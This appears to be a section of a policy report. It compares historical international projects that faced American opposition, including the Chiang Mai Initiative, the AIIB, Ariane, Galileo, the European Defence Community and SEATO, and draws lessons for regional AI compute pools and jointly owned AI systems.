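The swap network grew to $84 billion by the end of 2007, but each lender could refuse a request, and a country in trouble had to negotiate with several at once. In 2005 the members announced that they would combine the swaps into one agreement. By then China was among the world's largest holders of reserves and much more interested in regional cooperation. With the announcement, the members also demanded more Asian votes in the IMF. ASEAN+3 held about 13% of the votes then. Since 2016 it has held just over 18%, so its members can block decisions that need an 85% majority if they act together.

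The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation took effect in March 2010 with $120 billion. It operates under a single contract with weighted voting, and its members include all ten countries then in ASEAN. China and Japan each wanted to be the largest contributor, and they settled on 32% each, with Hong Kong's contribution counted in China's share. The members doubled the pool to $240 billion in 2014.

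The share that a country can draw without an IMF programme rose from 10% to 20% in 2005, although some ASEAN governments had wanted 50%, then to 30% in 2014 and 40% in March 2021.

Members had justified the IMF link partly on the grounds that no regional body could judge a borrower's finances. In 2011 they founded one in Singapore, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which began as a company and became an international organisation in 2016, according to AMRO. AMRO's *Empowering Financial Security* (2025) explains that members raised the share partly because they were confident in its growing ability to monitor economies. AMRO has no money to lend, so Sakakibara overstates the likeness when he now describes it as "the AMF revisited".

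### Has anyone ever drawn on it?

AMRO (2026) confirmed in a May policy paper that no member had activated the Chiang Mai Initiative's pool since 2010, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. No member used the earlier swaps either.

South Korea had the clearest opportunity to use the Chiang Mai Initiative in 2008. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, foreign investors pulled their money out, the won fell quickly and the central bank lost a large part of its reserves. South Korea could in principle draw $23.5 billion from its Chiang Mai partners, but about $7 billion was in yen and renminbi, and under the general rule only a fifth of the total, or $4.7 billion, was available without an IMF programme. Officials would have had to ask six governments for even that amount, and any of them could refuse. South Koreans also remembered the IMF's conditions of 1997, and a government that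 went back to the IMF risked alarming voters and markets.

In October the US Federal Reserve offered South Korea a $30 billion swap line, which immediately calmed the country's markets. The swap line was larger than the $23.5 billion that South Korea could in theory draw from its Chiang Mai partners, and it required no IMF programme. In December South Korea arranged further swaps with Japan and China outside the initiative. Former Thai finance minister Chalongphob Sussangkarn called the Chiang Mai arrangement "more symbolic than truly effective".

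AMRO gives a more favorable explanation for the pool's later record. It argues that the region has become more resilient, that members have other sources of help, and that governments in Europe and Latin America also left regional credit lines unused during the pandemic. This is reasonable, since a lack of use when there is no crisis doesn't make the pool a failure, and its existence alone may calm investors. But South Korea did need help in 2008, and it went elsewhere to get it.

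The members have tried to make the pool easier to use. In May 2025 they endorsed a Rapid Financing Facility for sudden shocks such as pandemics and natural disasters, which lends without conditions set in advance, according to the Thai newspaper Matichon. The Korea Times' *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect* (2026) reported that it took effect on 11 November 2026, eighteen months after the endorsement, once all 13 countries had completed their procedures.

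Members still only promise to lend, keeping their money until another member asks for it, but this may change. In May 2026 they approved a roadmap towards paid-in capital, according to The Nation's *ASEAN+3 speeds up emergency financing tool as global risks rise*. Members would then hand over money in advance. MacroScan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* points out that this would bring the arrangement closer than ever to the fund that Japan proposed in 1997.

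The Chiang Mai arrangement has therefore survived only in part. AMRO is operating, since it has staff and publishes its assessments. The lending pool is closer to dormant than to operating under the definitions used here. It has grown and acquired better rules, but it has never made a loan, and its predecessor did not help in the one serious test the arrangement has faced.

### American pressure, Chinese reluctance or cautious creditors?

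Commentators often say that the United States vetoed the Asian Monetary Fund. Nellor also calls it a veto, though he thinks the American position was arguably not unreasonable so early in the crisis, when Asian finance officials were still in denial about it. The United States clearly objected, and the Los Angeles Times reported within days of the Hong Kong meetings that the objection had led the countries concerned to backpedal in public. Sakakibara says the objection stopped the fund. He has an obvious interest in blaming Summers, but he also admits that he failed to win over Beijing in advance, which deserves some weight because it goes against his own interest.

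Sources agree less about how much support the fund had in Asia. *Beyond the Chiang Mai Initiative* (2024) holds that governments throughout the region received it well and that American, European and IMF objections defeated it. East Asia Forum (2022) describes a lukewarm response caused by distrust, particularly between Japan and China. Han's account of the Hong Kong meeting, with most governments in favour and two neutral, is closer to the first view.

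The fund probably did not need China's money. China had put $1 billion into the Thai rescue and Japan $4 billion, and Japan's reserves were far larger. But Summers saw the plan as a Japanese challenge to the United States, and Chinese sponsorship would have made that harder to argue. China's reluctance also owed something to American power, given the negotiations over the World Trade Organization. No account mentions an American threat to China, but Beijing could work out the risk without one.

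When ASEAN+3 negotiated the Chiang Mai swaps without the United States, the likely lenders also worried about lax lending, which suggests that this concern was more than a cover for American self-interest. Lenders had to answer to their own taxpayers, and the currency they would receive in exchange for their dollars would lose value in a crisis. China reportedly wanted to tie all lending to an IMF programme, while Malaysia wanted no link at all. They compromised by letting countries borrow 10% without a programme. China may still have been trying to please Washington in 2001, because it had not yet joined the World Trade Organization, but Amyx found that it still opposed any loosening of the link in 2005, several years after joining.

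The members returned to the idea of a fund in 1998, 2000 and 2010, which suggests that they wanted one and that American opposition did stop it in 1997. But they have also kept most of each loan tied to the IMF for a quarter of a century, and American pressure doesn't seem necessary to explain that. Most likely, Washington prevented a fund in the autumn of 1997, with some help from Japan's rushed diplomacy, and the region's own creditors then kept its successor weak.

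### From pooled reserves to pooled compute

The Chiang Mai members pledged reserves they already held. When they were negotiating the $120 billion agreement, their governments had about $3.5 trillion in reserves, according to GlobalCapital's *Chiang Mai*, so they pledged less than 4% of the total. They also didn't have to transfer the money. Thailand's central bank has set aside the country's $9.1 billion share within its own reserves, and a government spokeswoman said in February 2026 that the revised agreement would add nothing to the budget, according to MGR Online's *ครม.เคาะร่างแก้ความตกลง CMIM เสริมเกราะการเงินอาเซียน+3 เพิ่มกลไกช่วยฉุกเฉิน รับวิกฤตโลก* (2026).

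A compute pool usually has to start by buying chips that foreign companies design and make, and that Washington may refuse to license. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, all members of the Chiang Mai pool, can pledge more of their reserves without American permission, but since November 2026 they have needed it to import AI chips. In 1997 the United States had to persuade other governments to drop the Asian Monetary Fund, which they could have paid for themselves. It could stop a new compute pool without persuading anyone, by refusing the licences.

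Members could avoid this by pledging only chips they already own. Each would keep its machines at home and promise computing time on request, much as central banks promise dollars. This would cost them more than promising dollars, because reserves can earn interest until a crisis, whereas chips lose value as newer models appear and unused computing time can't be saved for later. It is also much harder to use chips in six countries for one large training run than to combine six countries' dollars into one large loan, because the chips have to exchange data constantly as they work. Such a pool would suit researchers with many small jobs better than a group training a frontier model.

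A pool could fail even without American opposition if its members found better help elsewhere. In 2008 South Korea went to the Federal Reserve because it could provide more dollars than the country's Chiang Mai partners could, and sooner. A government that urgently needs chips might likewise prefer a bilateral deal with Washington to its share of a pool, and if the larger members all did this, the pool would be little used. Indonesia failed to get a swap line from the United States in 2008 and turned to China and Japan instead. Countries that expect Washington to refuse them chips have the most reason to want a pool that works, but they may also have the least to contribute to it.

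## When has a great power's opposition failed?

At least three international projects have survived American opposition. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 despite a US campaign against it. The United States had also campaigned against the Asian Monetary Fund, which Japan dropped in 1997. European governments approved the Ariane rocket in 1973 and began to pay for the satellite navigation system Galileo in 2002, both over American objections, though Galileo's backers had to change its design before it was secure.

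### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to lend for railways, power stations and other large works. The first members agreed on a Beijing headquarters and a target capital of $100 billion, according to *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, a brief from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Other countries had until 31 March 2015 to apply to become founding members.

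The United States has the largest vote in the World Bank, the IMF and the regional banks for Latin America and for the former communist countries of Europe (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A bank in Beijing would offer borrowers an alternative. American officials' public comments mostly expressed concern that it would lend with weak environmental and anti-corruption rules, but they also privately lobbied other countries to stay out. Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia, according to *Divisions emerge between Britain and US over China bank* (World Socialist Web Site, 2015). The site is openly hostile to American foreign policy, but its account is consistent with the fact that none of the three had applied by the beginning of March 2015.

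Britain applied to join the China-backed bank on 12 March. Its government wanted Chinese investment and more Chinese financial business for London. An unnamed American official complained to the Financial Times of "virtually no consultation" and of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China, according to The Global Treasurer's *US Concerns as UK Applies to Join China-backed Asia Bank* (2015). The president of the World Bank, which Washington was trying to protect, welcomed the new bank.

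France, Germany and Italy followed within a week. Of the three allies Washington had lobbied, South Korea and Australia joined before the deadline, and only Japan stayed out with the United States. The bank had 57 founding members. Brookings' *Dividing the West* called the episode an American diplomatic failure, and by the end of April President Obama was denying that his government had ever opposed other countries joining.

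New Zealand had joined before Britain without setting off a rush, but Britain was a much closer and larger ally, and it applied less than three weeks before the deadline. Until then, hesitant governments could stay out alongside their peers, but once Britain applied, they risked letting competitors write the rules and win the contracts. Refusing to join would not have stopped the bank, because China had enough money and enough Asian members to open it without any Europeans. This is close to what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

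### What the Europeans obtained and what China kept

The Europeans joined in time to help negotiate the bank's Articles of Agreement, which the founders began signing in June 2015. The Articles reserve three of the twelve seats on the board of directors for members from outside the region, and they let companies from any country compete for contracts the bank finances. China had earlier said it was willing to provide up to half the capital, but with so many members it provided under a third. It is hard to say how much of this the Europeans won by bargaining, because China wanted them for the bank's reputation and credit rating and so had its own reasons to offer attractive terms.

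They did not remove China's veto. In March 2015 Chinese negotiators had reportedly offered to do without one, but China has one under the Articles because of how they count votes. Members get votes for the shares they hold. They also divide "basic votes", which make up 12% of the total, equally among themselves, and each founder gets another 600, according to a filing by the AIIB. China had 30.34% of the capital at the signing, as GTR's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* reported. With 57 members, its voting power worked out as follows:

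| Kind of vote | Part of all votes | China's portion of that kind | Added to China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 85.0% | 30.34% | 25.80% |
| Basic votes | 12.0% | 1 in 57 | 0.21% |
| Founding member votes | 3.0% | 1 in 57 | 0.05% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **26.06%** |

The most important decisions need a "super majority", which is two-thirds of the governors (one per member) who together hold three-quarters of the voting power. All the other members together have 73.94%, about one percentage point too little, so China can block these decisions. It would lose this veto only if its share fell to 25% or less. In 2023, after the membership had nearly doubled, International Intrigue's *China's development bank just got a tad bigger* put China's share at 26.6%.

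China's veto covers decisions that need a super majority, such as suspending a member, raising the bank's capital, electing its president or amending its Articles. GTR overstated the veto by taking it to cover investment decisions, since the directors can approve an ordinary loan by simple majority. The governors can also admit a new member with less than a super majority. China can therefore block changes to the bank's basic design on its own, but it needs other members' votes to get a contested loan through the board. The United States has a similar veto at the IMF, where it holds more than 15% of the votes and major decisions require 85%.

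The bank had 110 members in June 2025, according to Caproasia's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* (2025). When membership reached 109 in 2023, the members accounted for 81% of the world's population and 65% of its economic output, according to the AIIB (2023). All the major rating agencies give the bank their top grade, and it has approved tens of billions of dollars of financing, often alongside the World Bank. But Canada suspended its activity in the bank in 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it, which the bank denied.

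The AIIB's success does not settle the disagreement between Lipscy's theory and Farrell and Newman's. The bank sells bonds to American investors and files documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives Washington some control over how the bank raises money. Washington did not block those sales, so nobody knows whether the bank could have managed without them.

### Symphonie and the conditions for a launch

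In the 1960s the United States was the only Western country with rockets that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator. In 1965 President Johnson instructed government agencies not to help other countries build satellite systems that might compete with Intelsat, the American-led consortium for satellite communications. Washington also worried that rocket technology would help France build nuclear missiles.

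France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two Symphonie satellites together. They split the costs and contracts equally. This slowed the work, because officials had to reshuffle assignments whenever one country's firms got ahead, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). By December 1970, the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973.

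The Symphonie satellites were supposed to fly on Europa, a rocket with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. Europa kept failing, and in 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA about a launch. That October, NASA offered to provide one for a fee if the two sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. Any later commercial use would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch a satellite that might earn money.

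The United States also tightened its terms for launching later European satellites. In October 1970 a senior State Department official wrote that the United States would launch a regional system unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which Europeans understood to mean a two-thirds vote against. Four months later he wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 on its side under the first version and 52 under the second. Pressure from the American satellite industry led to the change.

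Washington also tried a reward, inviting Europe in 1969 to help build the Space Shuttle and NASA's other planned spacecraft. NASA's head hoped that Europeans would then give up their troubled rocket. They would have had to contribute about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what a launcher of their own was expected to cost. European negotiators said they couldn't afford both, so they would need a firm promise of American launches with no political conditions, but they never got one that satisfied them.

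### Europe builds Ariane

Europa failed again in November 1971, and the programme ended in early 1973. France had meanwhile designed a simpler replacement. At a conference in December 1972, it offered to pay most of the cost and carry the risk if it could be prime contractor and its partners paid 40%, according to the European Space Agency's history *Thirty-five years of Ariane* (2014).

Britain was content to use American rockets, and Germany was losing interest in a European one. The Belgian minister Charles Hanin brokered a deal that ministers approved at dawn on 1 August 1973. France got its launcher, Germany got Spacelab (a laboratory to fly on the American Shuttle), and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. Each had to support the others' projects to get its own. Britain agreed to contribute only a small sum to the rocket, at most £4.7 million, and did not join the programme,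 according to Hansard's *Rocket launcher development*.

The founding agreement, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst tussen bepaalde Europese Regeringen en de Europese Organisatie voor Ruimteonderzoek* (1974), shows how France kept nervous partners in the project. The direct cost of development was 2,060 million francs. If it rose by up to 20% for reasons other than inflation, the participants would share the increase in proportion to their contributions. France alone would pay the part of any increase between 20% and 35%, and no participant could withdraw in the meantime. On a 30% overrun, for example, the participants would have shared 412 million francs and France would have paid another 206 million. Above 35%, all the participants would consult on whether to continue. France also guaranteed budgeted contributions that other countries had not yet committed.

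Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, just under six and a half years after the ministers' decision and eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie. The *Ariane 1* entry in Astronautix, an enthusiast's encyclopedia and not the best authority, puts the development cost at 2 billion European currency units in 1986 prices. Thirteen years of inflation make that hard to compare with the original budget. In 1984 Ariane won 40% of the world's communications satellite launch business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned*.

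The Symphonie satellites flew long before Ariane. France and Germany accepted the American conditions in June 1974, confirmed that the satellites were experimental, and had them in orbit on American rockets by August 1975. American opposition therefore prevented the commercial use of Symphonie but failed to keep Europe dependent on American launches.

### Did the American conditions cause Ariane?

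ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says that the American launch terms led Europe to build Ariane. The company builds the rocket and obviously likes this story, but people who were involved support it. According to ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), Hanin called the terms "totally unacceptable" because they would have limited European satellites to serving Europe. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

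The conditions cannot be the whole cause, because European governments had begun the Europa programme several years before anyone asked NASA to launch Symphonie. France also wanted its own access to space for strategic reasons. Those earlier efforts had suffered mainly from the member states' competing industrial and political demands, as Venditti (2019) describes. The ministers approved Ariane only after France offered to take most of the financial risk and the other two large countries secured projects they preferred.

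The conditions probably had their greatest effect in this bargaining. After Europa's failures, buying American launches was the cheapest option, as Britain repeatedly said. French officials could answer that Europe might not be able to buy them for the satellites it most wanted. Without that argument, they would still have wanted a rocket but might well have found no one to share the cost.

### Galileo and the American military signal

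When the EU planned its Galileo navigation satellites, Europe had its own Ariane rockets and no longer needed to ask Washington for launches. The United States ran the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone could use but the American military controlled. European governments wanted a system under civilian control that no other country could switch off.

On 1 December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's signals might overlap with the M-code, a new encrypted military GPS signal. The letter, covered in an agency report in SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), arrived just before EU transport ministers met to discuss the project's funding. In a note published in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, the European Commission called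 the American action unjustified but said acceptable solutions were possible. The ministers postponed the decision, then released the money in March 2002.

Galileo's signal plan posed a real military problem for the United States. In a war, American forces wanted to jam the satellite navigation signals an enemy might use near the battlefield while continuing to use their own military signal, the M-code. They could do this if the M-code was on different frequencies from the signals they jammed. But the EU planned to put Galileo's encrypted government signal, the Public Regulated Service, on top of the M-code, so jamming one would jam the other. If an enemy obtained receivers for the European signal, the Americans would have to leave it alone or lose the use of their own. Some Europeans could see this overlap as an advantage, because it would protect Galileo from American jamming.

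The United States raised the matter with other allies. Its ambassador in Ottawa wrote to four Canadian ministers, and Canada's foreign minister replied in January 2003 supporting the American position, according to Scoop's *Cablegate*, a leaked diplomatic cable. In Rome that July, an Italian official told an American delegation that he still believed in a technical solution, according to another cable, Scoop's *Galileo*. The Americans answered that an overlap would put lives at risk in a war and that the dispute needed a political decision.

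The EU did have a reason to settle. European Sources Online pointed out that Galileo's frequencies were next to those of GPS, so the EU needed American cooperation to avoid interference. On 26 June 2004 the two sides signed an agreement at a summit in Ireland. The EU gave up the overlap and chose a different signal design for its encrypted service, which let each side jam the other's signals in a limited area without jamming its own military or government users. This concession ended the American opposition. The two sides also agreed on a common design for their free civilian signals, so that one receiver could easily use both systems.

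Europe kept nearly everything else it wanted, including its own satellites, civilian control and the encrypted service. Galileo began offering services to the public in December 2016. The long delay after 2004 came mostly from the EU's own difficulties. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and the EU had to pay for the system alone.

### What allowed the three projects to survive?

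| | AIIB | Ariane | Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one sponsor pay alone? | Yes, China | Not comfortably, but France paid most and insured its partners | No single country, but the EU could |
| Did the backers control the technology they needed? | They needed money more than technology | Yes, mainly through earlier French rockets | Yes, apart from the shared use of radio frequencies |
| Did an ally of the United States defect? | Yes, Britain and then many others | American allies founded it | American allies founded it |
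| Did a concession meet the main American fear? | No | No, though Symphonie stayed experimental | Yes, the EU moved its encrypted signal |

Money and technology come closest to explaining all three cases. The backers could pay, and the United States either did not control an essential input or, in the AIIB's case, chose not to withhold it. But these conditions are not enough. In 1997 Japan could have financed much of the Asian Monetary Fund from its own reserves and needed no American technology, yet it gave way to US opposition.

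A sponsor's willingness to put up with American displeasure may matter as much as its wealth. Japan depended on American military protection, and its government was unwilling to quarrel with Washington for long. China had no such protection to lose. France was an ally, but it had built its own nuclear weapons and left NATO's military command in 1966, partly so that it could disagree with the United States. Galileo is a less clear case, because most of its backers relied on NATO, and it is the only one of the three projects whose backers made the concession Washington wanted.

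Britain's defection greatly enlarged the AIIB and improved its standing, though China could have opened a smaller, mostly Asian bank without Britain. Allies had proposed the two space projects, so an ally's defection could hardly decide whether they went ahead. Washington found it awkward to threaten a whole group of allies over a rocket or a navigation signal, and it had no single reluctant member to pressure into withdrawing once France had covered the risk of the first project and the EU had approved the budget for the second.

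The United States also used only part of its power in each case. It did not close American bond markets to the AIIB. It had less reason to fear Ariane after 1972, because officials expected the Shuttle to make ordinary rockets obsolete. It objected to Galileo's signal overlap with GPS, and accepted the rest of the system once Europe gave that up. A more determined campaign might have stopped these projects.

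The Ariane rocket is the closest precedent for a consortium that cannot get American AI chips, since it replaced launches that Washington would supply only on its own terms. France started with engineers who had already put satellites into orbit on French rockets, and Ariane still took more than six years. France could also wait that long because Europe could meanwhile buy American launches for any satellite that did not compete with Intelsat.

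## What do failed and surviving security arrangements show?

In the cases discussed so far, the United States objected to something that other countries wanted to build. But in the 1950s and 1960s it supported two joint military projects in Europe, a common army and a nuclear-armed fleet, and its allies let both fail. In Asia, meanwhile, several governments wanted a joint defence pact, but Washington refused.

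### The European Defence Community

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe against a Soviet attack. The French, who had lived under German occupation six years earlier, did not want a new German army. In October 1950 their prime minister, René Pleven, proposed that Germans serve in a European army instead.

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community (EDC) on 27 May 1952. Its army would have had a common budget, bought equipment jointly and operated within NATO. All six countries had to ratify the treaty, so each had a veto.

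American officials at first suspected that Pleven was trying to delay German rearmament, but they became the plan's most powerful supporters. In December 1953, with France still undecided, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned NATO ministers in Paris that failure would force "an agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. Time, in *Western Europe Strong Words*, took this to mean that the United States might withdraw its forces from the Continent. Dulles also offered continued American military support once the European army existed, according to *Mr Dulles's Speech*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

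The warning annoyed the French, and EDC supporters complained that it had greatly harmed their cause, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Warning on E.D.C*. It was also not very believable. State Department officials had been looking for alternatives since the autumn of 1952, including bringing West Germany into NATO, according to the department's *Editorial Note*. If the United States could get German troops another way, it had little reason to abandon Europe over the EDC. French deputies had not seen the department's papers, but they could probably guess this.

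Pierre Mendès-France, who became prime minister in June 1954, asked the other five governments for changes at a conference in Brussels that August but did not get what he wanted. On 30 August the National Assembly rejected the treaty by voting 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate. Time's *France the Assassination* reported that Mendès-France and his cabinet abstained. Former prime minister Paul Reynaud protested that the Assembly had not even heard from Pleven or from Robert Schuman, who had signed the treaty.

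The American ambassador gave the same figures the next day, in a telegram published as Dillon (1954), *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State*. He thought nationalist anger at how France's partners had behaved in Brussels was a major factor, and he did not mention Dulles's warning. He also pointed out that this vote was only the first of four hurdles, and that the rest (the upper house, a second reading and a possible constitutional challenge) might have taken another three months.

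Mourlon-Druol, a historian of European integration, points to earlier causes. Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean War ended that July, so a German army seemed less urgent. The French elections of 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and the Communists, who both opposed the treaty. The plan had also become less attractive to France because German negotiators had removed the clauses in Pleven's version that discriminated against Germany. They won a German defence ministry and replaced a single commissioner, who would very probably have been French, with a board.

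Some opponents rejected any German army, while others objected to losing control of the French army. They could vote together against the treaty without agreeing on what should replace it.

West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, with the right to its own army. It also joined the Western European Union, an enlarged version of a 1948 defence pact. Britain, which had declined to join the EDC, now promised to keep forces on the Continent. Mourlon-Druol notes that Germany gained much more than it would have under the treaty the French deputies had rejected. But France kept its own army, and the Assembly narrowly approved the new arrangement.

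After the vote, Dulles announced in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* that the United States would have to reappraise its policies. Washington never carried out its threat. In March 1955 President Eisenhower offered the Western European Union assurances modelled on those he had offered the EDC, according to WITA's *Statement by the President of United States Policy* (1955). The Western European Union was largely dormant for decades because NATO organised the defence of Europe, and it closed in 2011.

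France was pivotal to the EDC because its partners were unlikely to form a European army with German troops but no French ones. American money and protection could not make up for the control over their own army that many French deputies thought they would lose.

### A nuclear fleet with an American veto

The United States next tried to share nuclear weapons. Many allies disliked depending on American weapons for their survival, and American officials worried that West Germany might eventually want its own. During the Eisenhower administration, Dulles said he could not contemplate "first and second class powers in NATO", as Hemmer and Katzenstein recount in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002).

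In December 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a Multilateral Force that NATO members would own jointly. The version that allies discussed from 1963 had 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. Sailors from several countries would serve on every ship, so that no government could easily withdraw a ship from the force. Firing a missile would require American consent.

An ally that joined would therefore pay for weapons it could not use on its own. It might also gain a veto, because most plans required the other main participants to agree before a launch. But blocking a launch by the fleet would not prevent a nuclear war, since the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons it could fire without asking the fleet's members.

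West Germany still wanted to join, because membership would have brought its status closer to that of Britain and France, which had their own nuclear weapons and much less to gain. Britain, which had just arranged to buy Polaris missiles for its own submarines, opposed the fleet. The Soviet Union objected to any German role, which made it harder to negotiate a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the plan faded away.

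Sailors from several NATO navies successfully ran an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, together in 1964 and 1965, so mixed crews were not the problem.

In December 1966 NATO founded the Nuclear Planning Group, which owns no missiles but gives defence ministers a place to discuss when and how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. In 1969 the group produced NATO's first guidelines on the initial use of tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield), working from a British and German draft. The group still exists, and every NATO member except France belongs to it.

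It has lasted partly because it requires so little of its members. The United States kept control of its weapons, and the allies did not have to pay for a fleet but could still influence American plans. West Germany would have been a battlefield in any war with the Soviet Union, so its government badly wanted to know which targets on its soil American planners were considering. Ministers could influence those plans before a war, when there was time to argue. In a crisis they would have had at best a right to be consulted, and perhaps only a few minutes to use it.

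### Control or identity in Asia?

In Asia the United States made a separate treaty with almost every ally, a pattern historians call "hub and spokes". Cha (2009) argues in *Powerplay* that it did this to control them. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan were fiercely anti-communist rulers who might start a war to strengthen themselves at home and drag the United States into it. Washington calculated that it could best restrain each of them through a tight alliance in which his country depended heavily on the United States. According to FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018), a review of Cha's later book, the strategy also meant preventing Taiwan and South Korea from working together.

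Japan fits less neatly because, as FPRI points out, its postwar leaders had no plans for expansion like Chiang's and Rhee's. In Cha's account, American officials wanted control there to keep communists out and rebuild the country as the engine of Asia's economy.

Hemmer and Katzenstein had earlier argued instead that American policymakers saw Europeans as roughly equal members of a shared community and Asians as foreign and inferior. A multilateral alliance gives weaker members more influence, and the Americans thought Europeans deserved it and could be trusted with it. Will Clayton, a former assistant secretary of state, told the Senate he hoped NATO would lead to a union of countries that shared American ideals of freedom and were "composed of the white race".

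Hemmer and Katzenstein also try to rule out explanations based on control or the type of threat. A general wish for control cannot explain why Washington treated the two regions differently, because separate treaties would have given it more freedom of action in Europe too. The difference between the threats, communist rebellion in Asia and Soviet invasion in Europe, cannot explain it either. The United States ran the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to Europe, through joint institutions when its main worry there was also communist subversion. The Korean War was a conventional invasion in Asia, yet it led to a stronger joint alliance in Europe and none in Asia.

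Cha's version of the control argument partly avoids this objection, because it rests on the danger that an ally might start a world war. That danger was greater in Asia, and few people in Washington saw it in European allies such as Belgium.

Hemmer and Katzenstein admit that their identity argument has weaknesses. They call the evidence on why Americans identified with Europe "relatively sketchy". Undemocratic Portugal also joined NATO for strategic reasons, because it controlled the Azores. The argument also has difficulty explaining why the United States signed a joint defence treaty with most Latin American governments in 1947, although they were much weaker and American officials often looked down on them.

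Hatch (2021), in *European integration Asian subordination*, attributes the difference to both cultural identity and political power. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, argues that most accounts focus too much on the United States, and that Asian countries developed their own norm against collective defence. That norm helps explain why India, Indonesia and Burma stayed out of American alliances, but Hemmer and Katzenstein report that many potential members of an Asian NATO wanted one.

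### The Pacific pact and SEATO

In 1949 Chiang, Rhee and the Philippine president, Elpidio Quirino, called for a Pacific pact, and Washington declined. Cha's theory would predict this, since a pact would have tied the United States to Chiang and Rhee, the two allies it most wanted to restrain.

The theory also fits what happened next. In early 1951 Dulles, who was negotiating the peace treaty with Japan, explored a pact among Pacific island countries that included Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, but not Taiwan or South Korea. The United States was thus willing to consider a group with Asian members, which counts against a strong version of the identity argument.

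Dulles found that memories of Japanese aggression made other countries reluctant to join a pact with Japan. The United States settled for separate treaties with the Philippines, with Japan, and with Australia and New Zealand. Hemmer and Katzenstein reply that Germany's neighbours had at least as much reason to object, and that the United States pushed them much harder. Washington spent years trying to get France to accept German soldiers, but gave up on the Pacific pact within months. Identity may help explain why American officials made so much less effort in Asia.

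In September 1954, a few days after the French vote on the EDC, the United States, Australia, Britain, France, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand signed the treaty that established the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO). Only the last two were in Southeast Asia. South Korea and Taiwan were again absent.

SEATO was much weaker than NATO. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, whereas SEATO's treaty called such an attack a threat to peace and safety. SEATO had no unified command and no forces of its own. Hemmer and Katzenstein describe how the State Department tried to stop people from using the name "SEATO" because it sounded too much like "NATO".

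SEATO's members soon disagreed about the wars it was supposed to deal with. France and Britain resisted intervention in Laos, and Thailand worried that other members could block help. In 1962 the United States reassured Thailand that its commitment did not depend on the other members' agreement, which also made SEATO less necessary.

France stopped taking an active part in SEATO during the 1960s. Pakistan left after SEATO gave it no help in its 1971 war with India. Communist forces won in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975, and SEATO closed in June 1977. The American promise to Thailand remained because the underlying treaty stayed in force and Washington had already said it would act alone. The main benefit of membership had always been American protection, which members could get without an organisation.

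### A nuclear-free zone without the nuclear powers

Southeast Asian governments later set up a security arrangement that needed no American sponsor. They signed a treaty in Bangkok in December 1995 that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it took effect in March 1997. Members promise not to develop, acquire or control nuclear weapons, and not to let anyone station or test them on their territory. Each member can still decide whether to let foreign warships visit its ports.

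A separate protocol asks the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to respect the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or within the zone. The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and other naval powers object that this could restrict their ships and submarines in waters where they claim freedom of navigation. On a strict reading, the protocol would bar a submarine in the zone from firing a nuclear missile even at a target thousands of miles away. The members planned a signing ceremony for 2012 but postponed it because some nuclear powers wanted to attach reservations.

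In 2026 the treaty's parties are all 11 members of ASEAN, including its newest, Timor-Leste. None of the five nuclear powers had signed the protocol by the end of 2025. China had repeatedly said it was ready to sign, and Malaysia's foreign minister said in July 2025 that China had promised to do so without reservations. A Chinese signature would commit only China, though it might embarrass the other four.

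The treaty can operate without these signatures because its members mainly make promises about their own conduct, such as not building a bomb, which they can keep without American permission. Members also gave up little by making these promises, since all of them had separately agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and none was close to having any. The zone has therefore probably changed their behaviour little. Only the nuclear powers can promise not to attack the members, and the treaty has so far failed to secure that promise.

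### Shared AI systems with military uses

The Multilateral Force is the closest parallel to a jointly owned AI system that armed forces could use. If one state decides what the system may do, as it would under some proposals for a joint AI project, the other members might reasonably question what they get for their money. A veto over the system's military use would not help them much if the leading state had equally good models of its own.

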